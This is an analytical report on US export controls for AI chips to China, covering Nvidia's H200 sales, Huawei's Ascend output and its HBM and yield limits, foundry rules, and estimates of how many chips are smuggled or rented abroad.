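Forty thousand H200s are about 2 percent of China's compute at the end of 2025, but they can matter more to the companies that got them. A developer running 10,000 H200s for a year at 40 percent utilisation could carry out about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or 13 percent of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

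On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Huang resigned that month, announced the end of shipments without giving a reason. BIS had filed its new rule on remote access the day before, but Beijing's refusal to approve large imports would be enough to explain the decision.

### The argument for selling

Huang argued for these sales for years. He said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Revenue from the sales pays for the next generation of chips. The sales also keep Chinese developers writing for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which makes switching to another company's chips expensive. And each H200 sold in China could mean one fewer Ascend sold by Huawei.

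Revenue is a weaker reason to sell to China when chips are in short supply. Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card that Chinese companies are allowed to buy and plan to use mostly for running models. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that total Chinese orders have passed six million cards at about $11,400 each, or $68 billion. But Nvidia can make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027, and it told partners to expect 5 to 10 percent of what they had ordered. A later report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, puts the figure much lower. Nvidia is expected to use much of its TSMC capacity for Rubin instead. As long as it can sell everything it makes to other customers, losing China costs it far less than the size of the Chinese market suggests.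 The 2025 write-off was different because Nvidia had already made those chips for China.

The same orders are the best evidence for the argument about software, because Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products after four years of controls and official pressure. Some of this demand comes from scarcity, though. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, points out that Chinese companies had avoided a very similar card, the RTX 6000D, in 2025 because it cost too much for what it could do. After Nvidia discontinued it, its price in China doubled.

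Making Chinese companies dependent on H200s also requires Beijing's cooperation. The Chinese government can see the policy's purpose, particularly since Lutnick explained it on television. It can let in enough H200s to relieve a shortage without letting companies come to rely on them. Tang and Tran expected this in February, describing H200 imports as a possible temporary bridge while Chinese production grows.

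### The argument against

Opponents of the sales argue that H200s add compute China can't produce for itself and do nothing to slow its own chipmaking. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. He wrote before the January rule, which capped sales at about a third of that number. The cap does less to weaken his comparison of the chips themselves. Huawei's own roadmap has no chip that beats the H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027.

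McGuire was less convincing on Beijing's motives. He thought its refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington's approval of the H200 in December 2025 seemed to support this, but Beijing then held back the H200 too for most of 2026. It may have been waiting for Blackwell, but a simpler explanation is that it was protecting a market for Huawei, which also fits the instruction to use Chinese chips for running models.

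### What market shares can and can't tell

Both sides appeal to market shares, and the figures look dramatic.

| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 95% | Not given | Nvidia's claim |
| 2025 | 55% | about 20% | IDC, cards shipped |
| 2026 | 8% | about 50% | Bernstein projection |

The IDC numbers, which Tom's Hardware took from Reuters, cover four million cards: 2.2 million from Nvidia, 812,000 from Huawei, 160,000 from AMD and most of the rest from smaller Chinese companies. *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) includes the Bernstein projection and also gives Nvidia a 39 percent share for 2024. That is below IDC's figure for 2025, even though the H20 was banned for three months that year, so the two firms must be counting different things. Huang described Nvidia's share as "effectively nothing", but he was talking about data-centre chips and lobbying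 for permission to sell them.

IDC's total also mixes strong and weak cards. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the ban began. At $12,000 each, that is fewer than 400,000 cards. Many of the 2.2 million Nvidia cards in IDC's total must therefore have been less powerful, or have come from other quarters and channels.

Nearly all of Huawei's projected rise from 20 to 50 percent of the market could come from Nvidia's departure. If Nvidia's 2.2 million cards had disappeared from the 2025 market and Huawei had still shipped 812,000, Huawei's share would have been 45 percent. A supporter of sales would say that refusing them handed the market to Huawei, but Huawei's share could grow this much without it selling any more chips.

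H200 sales would hurt Huawei only if they left it with Ascend chips it couldn't sell. Huawei is short of HBM and its customers are short of chips, so it can probably sell whatever it makes. The argument that these sales hurt Huawei is stronger over a longer period, because Huawei and its suppliers decide how much to invest based on expected demand. But the Chinese state pays for much of that investment and can reserve customers for Huawei whatever Nvidia offers.

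Only about 4 percent of the permitted H200s reached the mainland, so the policy never got a full trial, and what happened in 2026 is mostly evidence about Beijing's choices. Still, the case against selling the H200 looks stronger as long as chips are scarce. The sales would certainly give China more compute. They would hurt Huawei only if there were a surplus of chips, and they would make China dependent on American chips only if Beijing allowed the purchases, which it won't. Selling H20s is easier to defend, at least if the aim is only to hold back training.

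### Signs that a sales policy is failing

A government that allows chip sales to China in order to weaken Huawei should track orders for Huawei's Ascend chips. If large numbers of American chips arrive and Ascends still sell out at the same price, the sales are adding to China's compute without displacing Huawei's chips. Unsold Ascends, price cuts or delayed factory plans would suggest that the policy was working.

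Developers' software choices are a slower signal. Chinese developers are becoming less dependent on CUDA if they train major models on Huawei's Ascend chips, or release models that run on them from the first day, even while they can get Nvidia chips. Orders for Nvidia chips wouldn't show whether this is happening, because a company short of compute will buy almost anything.

Prices outside official channels show whether licensed sales are meeting demand. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $920,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. Licensed sales on a useful scale should have lowered both that price and the reward for getting chips by other routes.

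Licensed chips may also reach buyers that the rule was meant to exclude. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the US Entity List, named a supplier in October for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The tender doesn't confirm delivery or give the cards' origin, so it could equally point to smuggling. BIS would need to match serial numbers to licences to tell whether the cards were licensed or smuggled. Two cards are a very small leak, but a few hundred at a listed weapons laboratory would be much more serious.

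## Estimating how many AI chips China can make

With H200 shipments stopped, most of China's new data-centre chips will have to come from its own factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce, so a forecast of Huawei's output covers most of the total. The calculation uses the same steps as for Nvidia, from machines to wafers, working dies, memory and finished packages. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, less than 4 percent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia.

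### The machines China can buy

| Date | Government | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | No exports of EUV machines to China |
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for tools, and for help from Americans, at Chinese fabs that make advanced chips |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for the more advanced DUV machines |
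| December 2024 | United States | More tools, including some made abroad, and HBM |

The refusal to sell EUV machines covers all of China, and it has held. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party credits it with keeping Chinese fabs from producing 5 nm chips at scale. Later US rules mostly depend on what each fab makes. The October 2022 threshold for logic chips was 16 nm or finer, so a fab that declared an older process could still buy most tools.

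Chinese fabs stocked up on foreign chipmaking tools. The Committee reports that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, and that the country spent $38 billion on foreign toolmakers' products and services in 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), points out that export rules still let ASML ship its NXT:1980 DUV machine to China, even to some SMIC sites, although it can make 7 nm chips if the fab accepts low throughput and yield.

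Delays in allied export controls have also helped Chinese buyers. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules and expects their governments to adopt matching ones. According to Patel and colleagues, this often takes six months or never happens, and Chinese fabs use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

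Servicing is another gap in the controls. The Committee cites a Financial Times report from December 2025 that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand components and help from engineers at other companies, well enough to keep making 7 nm chips. American officials can do little to check this, because they need China's permission to visit a fab, which can take months, and Chinese security staff escort them.

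The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would extend controls on the hardest-to-replace tools to every buyer in China and forbid servicing controlled tools at advanced Chinese fabs, even if the original sale was legal. It covers immersion DUV machines, an older kind of lithography tool second only to EUV. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). After that, the US would close the remaining gaps itself, for example with the foreign direct product rule. The Dutch government opposes the bill, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that it would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk.

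Congressional leaders have attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The negotiated text of 8 December includes the act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), but both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

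If the bill passes, the ban on new machines would affect Huawei's output slowly, because SMIC already has more logic capacity than Huawei can use. The ban on servicing could reduce that output sooner. Memory makers also use immersion DUV machines, so the larger effect may be on China's supply of HBM.

### SMIC's process and China's own lithography

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, is about half as dense as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Its successor, N+4, should raise the density from 113 million to about 137 million transistors per square millimetre. But TSMC plans a 1.6 nm process by 2028, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its roughly twofold density advantage through 2030. SMIC could print finer patterns with more DUV passes, but each pass takes machine time and ruins some dies.

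A Chinese EUV machine would remove this limit. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but hadn't yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects China's efforts to succeed only after 2030. Volume production could come years after the first working chip, since ASML needed many years to get from prototypes to machines that a fab could run all day.

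Wafer quality is a bigger problem for Huawei than wafer quantity. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and finer at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these estimates conservative. Huawei is also building its own fabs, which together might produce more than SMIC. The House committee, however, writes that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic in volume. This seems inconsistent with the phones and accelerators that contain SMIC's chips, unless "advanced" means finer than 7 nm.

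### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Much of Huawei's recent output used dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC. In October 2024 researchers found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. According to the House committee, Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered nearly three million of these dies as if they were its own products, and they went to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei spent roughly $500 million on the wafers, or about $170 a die.

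Those dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 units in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Together these used about 2 million dies. Even if a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed only 2.5 million, and it had received more than 2.9 million. SMIC was also making Ascend dies in these years, so the figures don't show that it failed. But shipments up to 2025 are weak evidence of how many dies SMIC can make.

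Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei obtained server processors made with TSMC's 5 nm process, and that Chinese companies were still placing orders through shell companies in September 2025.

### The rule for foundries

The Sophgo orders showed how much American export controls depend on what customers tell a foundry about a chip's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in January 2025 that contracts sometimes forbid the foundry to analyse design files. If another company packages the chip, the foundry may never see the final product. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits.

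Huawei's die may well be an example. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made at 7 nm, has 54 billion transistors on 826 mm². At that density, a 665 mm² die like those in the 910C would have about 43 billion transistors and wouldn't have triggered the warning on its own.

The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made at 16 nm or finer is a controlled data-centre chip, and need a licence to ship it anywhere, unless they can use one of three exceptions. In November 2026 BIS closed two of them to designers from certain countries:

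| Exception | Condition | Designers from listed countries since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer has temporary authorisation | Still available to designers that qualify |
| Foundry's own check | The foundry packages the chip outside China and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Closed |
| Packager's check | A packaging company approved by BIS confirms the transistor count | Closed |

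For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Temporary authorisation is for designers that are based in Taiwan or certain allied countries and have no Chinese parent company. Since 13 April 2026, it has lasted only 180 days and has required an application for full approval, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini.

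The House committee called the transistor exceptions a fundamental flaw, and the arithmetic supports this. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,800, or about 200 TPP per billion transistors. An equally efficient chip with 29 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,700, well above the 4,800 at which any data-centre chip needs a licence. Shipping such a chip to China was still illegal, because the exceptions removed the presumption but left the performance limits in place. But in practice, the foundry was again relying on what its customer told it about the chip's speed.

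BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) stopped designers in places where advanced chips need a licence from using the two exceptions. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, lists these places as China, Russia and other countries of concern, plus the five that the same rule added to the licence list. Morrison Foerster points out that the restriction also covers designers whose ultimate parent company is in one of these places. A Chinese firm can therefore no longer order small AI dies from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry through a Malaysian subsidiary based on their transistor count. It could still try through a company elsewhere whose owners it hides, so foundries now have to work harder to find out who owns their customers.

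### Yield and the smaller die

Huawei's 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. The Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, has two of about 400 mm² each and weaker specifications. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, since the 950 depends much more on SMIC than the 910C does.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. Under the formula from the section on costs, that implies a defect density of −ln(0.7) / 1.37, or about 0.26 per cm². The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on the 910C had risen from about 20 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year. For a 665 mm² die, those yields imply about 0.24 and 0.14 defects per cm². Some of those dies probably came from TSMC, so SMIC's own yields may have been worse.

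A wafer holds about 80 candidate dies of 665 mm² or 143 of 400 mm².

| Defects per cm² | Die size | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Accelerators per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 665 mm² | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| 0.26 | 400 mm² | 35% | 50 | 25 |
| 0.14 | 665 mm² | 39% | 32 | 16 |
| 0.14 | 400 mm² | 57% | 82 | 41 |

At the higher defect density, the smaller die gives Huawei three and a half times as many accelerators per wafer, each with 60 percent as much silicon, so the total working silicon roughly doubles. The gain is smaller on a process with fewer defects, so it is practical for Nvidia to use dies of about 800 mm² but not for Huawei.

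Epoch AI expects 1.07 million of Huawei's Ascend 950s in 2026. If a fifth of the packages fail, making that many requires 2.7 million good dies. At the higher defect density, that takes about 4,400 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity. With 665 mm² dies, the share would have been more than a quarter. Phone processors compete for the same wafers.

### Memory

HBM limits Huawei's output in 2026. China's requests in the 2025 trade talks also suggest this. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but didn't ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

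The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and gave exporters until 31 December to comply (BIS, 2024). The restrictions had been expected for months. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between announcement and enforcement, by Patel and colleagues' count, and Chinese companies ended up with 13 million from all suppliers. Each 910C accelerator uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million accelerators.

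Epoch AI works out how much was left for 2026 as follows:

- 13 million stacks of 16 GB hold 208 million GB. If Huawei got 80 percent, it had 166 million GB.
- From late 2024 to the end of 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB, which contain 97 million GB. If a fifth of packages failed, it used up 122 million GB.
- The remaining 45 million GB would fill 350,000 more 910C packages, of which 280,000 would work.

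Smuggled HBM adds to this. Epoch AI treated unusually high monthly revenue at two Samsung distributors that allegedly supply China as a sign of smuggling, and converted the excess into memory at $15 per GB. It estimates that HBM smuggled in 2025 left Huawei with enough extra in its stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs, which raises the total for 2026 to 430,000. Epoch AI calls this part of the estimate highly speculative.

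China's own HBM comes mainly from CXMT, its largest memory maker, with a little from the smaller XMC. CXMT processed about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis forecasts that it will reach 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from the start of a wafer to a finished accelerator, so wafers started after July 2026 count toward 2027 output. The sixfold expansion therefore adds fairly little to output in 2026.

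Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by designing a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. It probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950PR reads its memory 40% as fast as the 950DT, which has the same logic dies, so it is better suited to processing users' prompts than to writing answers.

### The total for 2026

By its 8-bit speed, an Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e. Epoch AI's total implies that a 910C counts as about 0.8.

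| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, with 2025's smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million accelerators are equivalent to 23 million H100s, or 3.9 H100e per chip, compared with 0.59 for the average Ascend. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is nearly seven times as powerful. Huawei's total output in H100e is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's, and only 6 percent at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei.

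The H100e figures probably overstate Huawei's output a little. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance in practice. Counting each 910C as 0.6 H100e would lower the total to about 800,000.

Foreign HBM matters more for future production, because it goes into 43 percent of this year's H100 equivalents (H100e) and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese HBM alone is enough for only 121,000 H100e, about half a percent of Nvidia's output.

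Other Chinese designers add perhaps 220,000 H100e, if Huawei's share of domestic production is 80 percent. Cambricon is the best known, and Patel and colleagues report that its chips are popular with ByteDance. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production. These designers need SMIC's wafers and, above all, HBM. Huawei's own fabs could free up wafers at SMIC, but the designers would still compete with Huawei for HBM, so most of their growth over the next two years would reduce Huawei's output. Enflame has had some chips made at TSMC, and it is disputed whether its S60 falls under the American controls.

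### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's forecast for 2027 and 2028 leaves out stockpiles, smuggling and substitutes for HBM. It assumes that CXMT will process 55,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei will get 70 percent of CXMT's output in 2027 and 65 percent in 2028. It also assumes that XMC will produce a tenth as much as CXMT and sell all of it to Huawei. In the forecast, Nvidia gets 44 percent of the world's HBM in both years.

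On these assumptions Huawei makes just under 1 million H100e in 2028 and Nvidia nearly 100 million. The gap is the product of two ratios:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per GB of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

By 2028 China has far more memory, but Nvidia's chips do much more with each gigabyte, so the weakness of Huawei's chips becomes almost as important as the shortage of HBM. Huawei does better on total memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models. Its total rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's to 3.2 percent.

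Even large-scale smuggling of HBM would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from domestic suppliers, at a cost of over $40 billion. Smuggling on that scale would be almost impossible to hide, and Huawei would still produce about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI makes only a rough calculation for 2030, using deliberately generous numbers. Some analysts expect China to process 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month by then. If it processed 2 million and used 30 percent for HBM, it would have 600,000 HBM wafers a month, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, less than Nvidia is making in 2026. This suggests that China's total output would lag by at least four years, similar to the three to four years that Epoch AI finds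 for individual chips.

### Packages and stacked logic

China is comparatively strong in packaging, the last step in the chain. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign companies for decades. Huawei will need their skill, because its roadmap doubles performance with each generation from the 950 to the 970, due in late 2028, while SMIC's next process increases transistor density by only about 20 percent. If performance grew only with the number of transistors, a fourfold gain would take 3.3 times as much silicon, or about 2,700 mm². That is nearly seven dies of the present size in one package. If each die has a 98 percent chance of surviving assembly, 96 percent of packages with two dies work but only 87 percent of those with seven, and each failed seven-die package wastes more silicon and memory.

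Huawei also connects more chips into one system than Nvidia does. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's usual rack, although chips at opposite ends of the SuperPoD have to share connections. This year's 950 chips would fill only about 130 of these systems.

Huawei is counting on a technique it calls LogicFolding to improve its chips after 2030. The technique stacks two layers of logic and joins them copper to copper, rather than printing smaller transistors. This also shortens the wires between the layers. Huawei is trying it first on its phone processors, and reports that the 2026 version has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre of footprint and uses 41 percent less power. The first stacked Ascend, the 990, should follow in 2030. Huawei aims to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

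Moving die stacking from phones to accelerators will be hard. If 70 percent of phone dies work, 49 percent of two-layer stacks have two good dies. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies work, so fewer than 2 percent of stacks would. With 400 mm² dies, about 12 percent of stacks would work. Huawei could avoid most of this loss by testing dies before bonding them, but it would then have to align each one separately. An accelerator also gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and heat from the inner layer has to escape through the other layer.

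Export controls do little to prevent chip stacking, because most of the bonding machines are unrestricted. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. But stacking won't necessarily let Huawei catch up, because Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic too, in 2028, on TSMC's 1.6 nm process.

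### Why the forecasts disagree

| Forecast of Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all Chinese AI chips) | 200,000 | | |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM only | |
| McGuire, December 2025, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
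| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as an aggressive assumption and as twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now considers it the most likely figure. McGuire wrote that SemiAnalysis had forecast 200,000 to 300,000 chips for 2025, but Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had forecast 805,000. He may have used their 2026 estimate by mistake. The correction doesn't change his conclusion, because even in his high case Huawei would have 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

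Patel and colleagues were right about the HBM shortage but expected it to cut Huawei's output in 2026. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei went ahead with the 950PR, which uses it and makes up half of this year's units. Their figure for chips with Chinese HBM looks close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but they counted 910Cs, which have 128 GB of memory each, while Epoch AI counted 950DTs, which have 96 GB. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to get only 60 to 72 percent as much memory from Chinese suppliers as Patel and colleagues did.

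The optimistic forecasts mostly overstate how many finished accelerators China can make, because they start from the number of logic dies its fabs could produce, and most of those dies would have no memory. Patel and colleagues calculate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, and SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. These are reasonable estimates of fab capacity.

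Three inputs explain most of the remaining disagreement:

| Input | If the estimate is too low | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM output | Doubling it adds about 120,000 H100e in 2026 but nearly doubles Huawei's output in 2028 | The maker and capacity of the memory in 950DTs sold in 2027 |
| Leftover foreign HBM | If Huawei got all 13 million stacks instead of 80 percent, it could make 260,000 more 910Cs, or about 200,000 H100e | Whether new 910Cs keep appearing in 2027, and the production dates on their memory |
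| SMIC's yield | Almost no effect in 2026, more once HBM is plentiful | Die sizes in the Ascend 960, and the share of SMIC's wafers that Huawei books |

If the first two estimates were both wrong in Huawei's favour by these amounts, its output in 2026 would be about 1.2 million H100e, only 5 percent of Nvidia's. The forecast for 2028 is much less certain because it depends almost entirely on CXMT. Huawei lists the 950DT with either 96 or 144 GB of memory. Epoch AI assumes that this year's chips have 96 GB, so large deliveries of the 144 GB version would be an early sign that Huawei has more HBM than the model allows.

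## Estimating the chips China smuggles in or rents abroad

Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that are not included in Nvidia's licensed sales. Smugglers bring some of these chips into China in breach of American export controls. Chinese companies rent others remotely from data centres abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Nobody keeps a public register of either kind, so any total is an estimate.

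### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts with twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists allege that chips went missing or were sent on to China.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | about 18,000 | about 18,000 |
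| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

The rows are rounded, so they don't add up exactly. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the compute, partly because many of the chips in those two cases are Blackwells, which count for more than one H100 each.

The total could be too high, since most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It could also be too low, because it leaves out smuggling that nobody has discovered. Epoch AI corrects for both, roughly as follows:

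smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports / share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged Super Micro servers reached China, and the middle of that range is 106,000 H100e. Its range for Megaspeed starts at zero. If half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, they add 56,000, and the other cases add 30,000, for a total of about 190,000. Multiplying by 80 percent, Epoch AI's middle value for the accuracy of the reports, leaves 153,000. Dividing that by 25 percent, its middle value for the share of smuggling that is detected, gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's own simulation, which drew random values for every uncertain input, produced a median of 530,000.

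Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The same calculation gives 1.5 million H100e at a detection rate of 10 percent, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and 190,000 at 80 percent, the top. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for this method is almost the same, from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI based its guess at the detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion, about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, about 33 percent. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments.

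The correction also magnifies any error in the known cases, because each alleged H100e that reached China adds 3.2 to the total (0.8 / 0.25). The estimate would be about 790,000 if all of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China and about 430,000 if none did.

Epoch AI's other estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and vendors have to be visible enough to find customers. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, a method Epoch AI took from CNAS. American newspapers found between 70 and 100 vendors in 2024. The middle values for that year are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips each, or 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 144,000. Sales per vendor are the weakest input, ranging from 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and a few very large vendors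 could raise the total a lot. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the known cases, and reached a final median estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. Averaging narrowed the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two methods are independent. Both rely on some of the same journalists and cases, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

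Other published estimates are similar, but they are not independent either. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from that figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025.

### What trade statistics add

Customs data provide evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors or journalists finding a case. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, points out that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

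Much of this mismatch could arise without any crime. Taiwan records exports by destination, while China records imports by country of origin. If a Taiwanese factory sells a server to a Malaysian distributor, who resells it to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Licensed H200s probably also widen the gap, because they travel through the United States. A ratio as large as 75 may mostly reflect how few servers Taiwan ships directly to China.

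Prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of Malaysian and Indonesian server shipments by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000, after a steep rise in 2026. Eight H200s cost about $320,000 and eight B300s about $440,000, so the average is close to the price of an eight-chip AI server. But the average doesn't show whether the chips were licensed H200s or banned B300s, and it could also come from a mix of cheap servers and a few complete racks worth millions of dollars each.

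Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, though not all of it went directly to China. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips. Those chips would equal 220,000 H100e if they were H200s, or about 500,000 H100e if they were B300s. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100e, so the customs data would be consistent with smuggling at a similar rate in 2026 but don't establish it.

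SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At CoreWeave's 1,470 watts per H100, that is about 1 million H100s. B200s need less power for the same compute, so if all the chips were B200s, the total would be 1.8 million H100e. (Both numbers would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts included cooling.)

This estimate is well above Epoch AI's median, but it covers most of another year. If smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, Epoch AI's total would reach about 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2026, so the two estimates may be closer than they appear.

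SemiAnalysis relies partly on private data and partly on the gap between the number of chips suppliers ship and the smaller number that data centres outside China seem to contain. Small counting errors can change that gap a lot. Of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million probably weren't running yet. Overlooking just 5 percent of the world's total would make 1 million appear to be missing.

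### Megaspeed, Super Micro and Nvidia's change of position

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. According to Grunewald, it reportedly imported at least 136,000 of the chips between 2023 and November 2025, for $4.6 billion or more. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 missing chips are the ones in Epoch AI's table.

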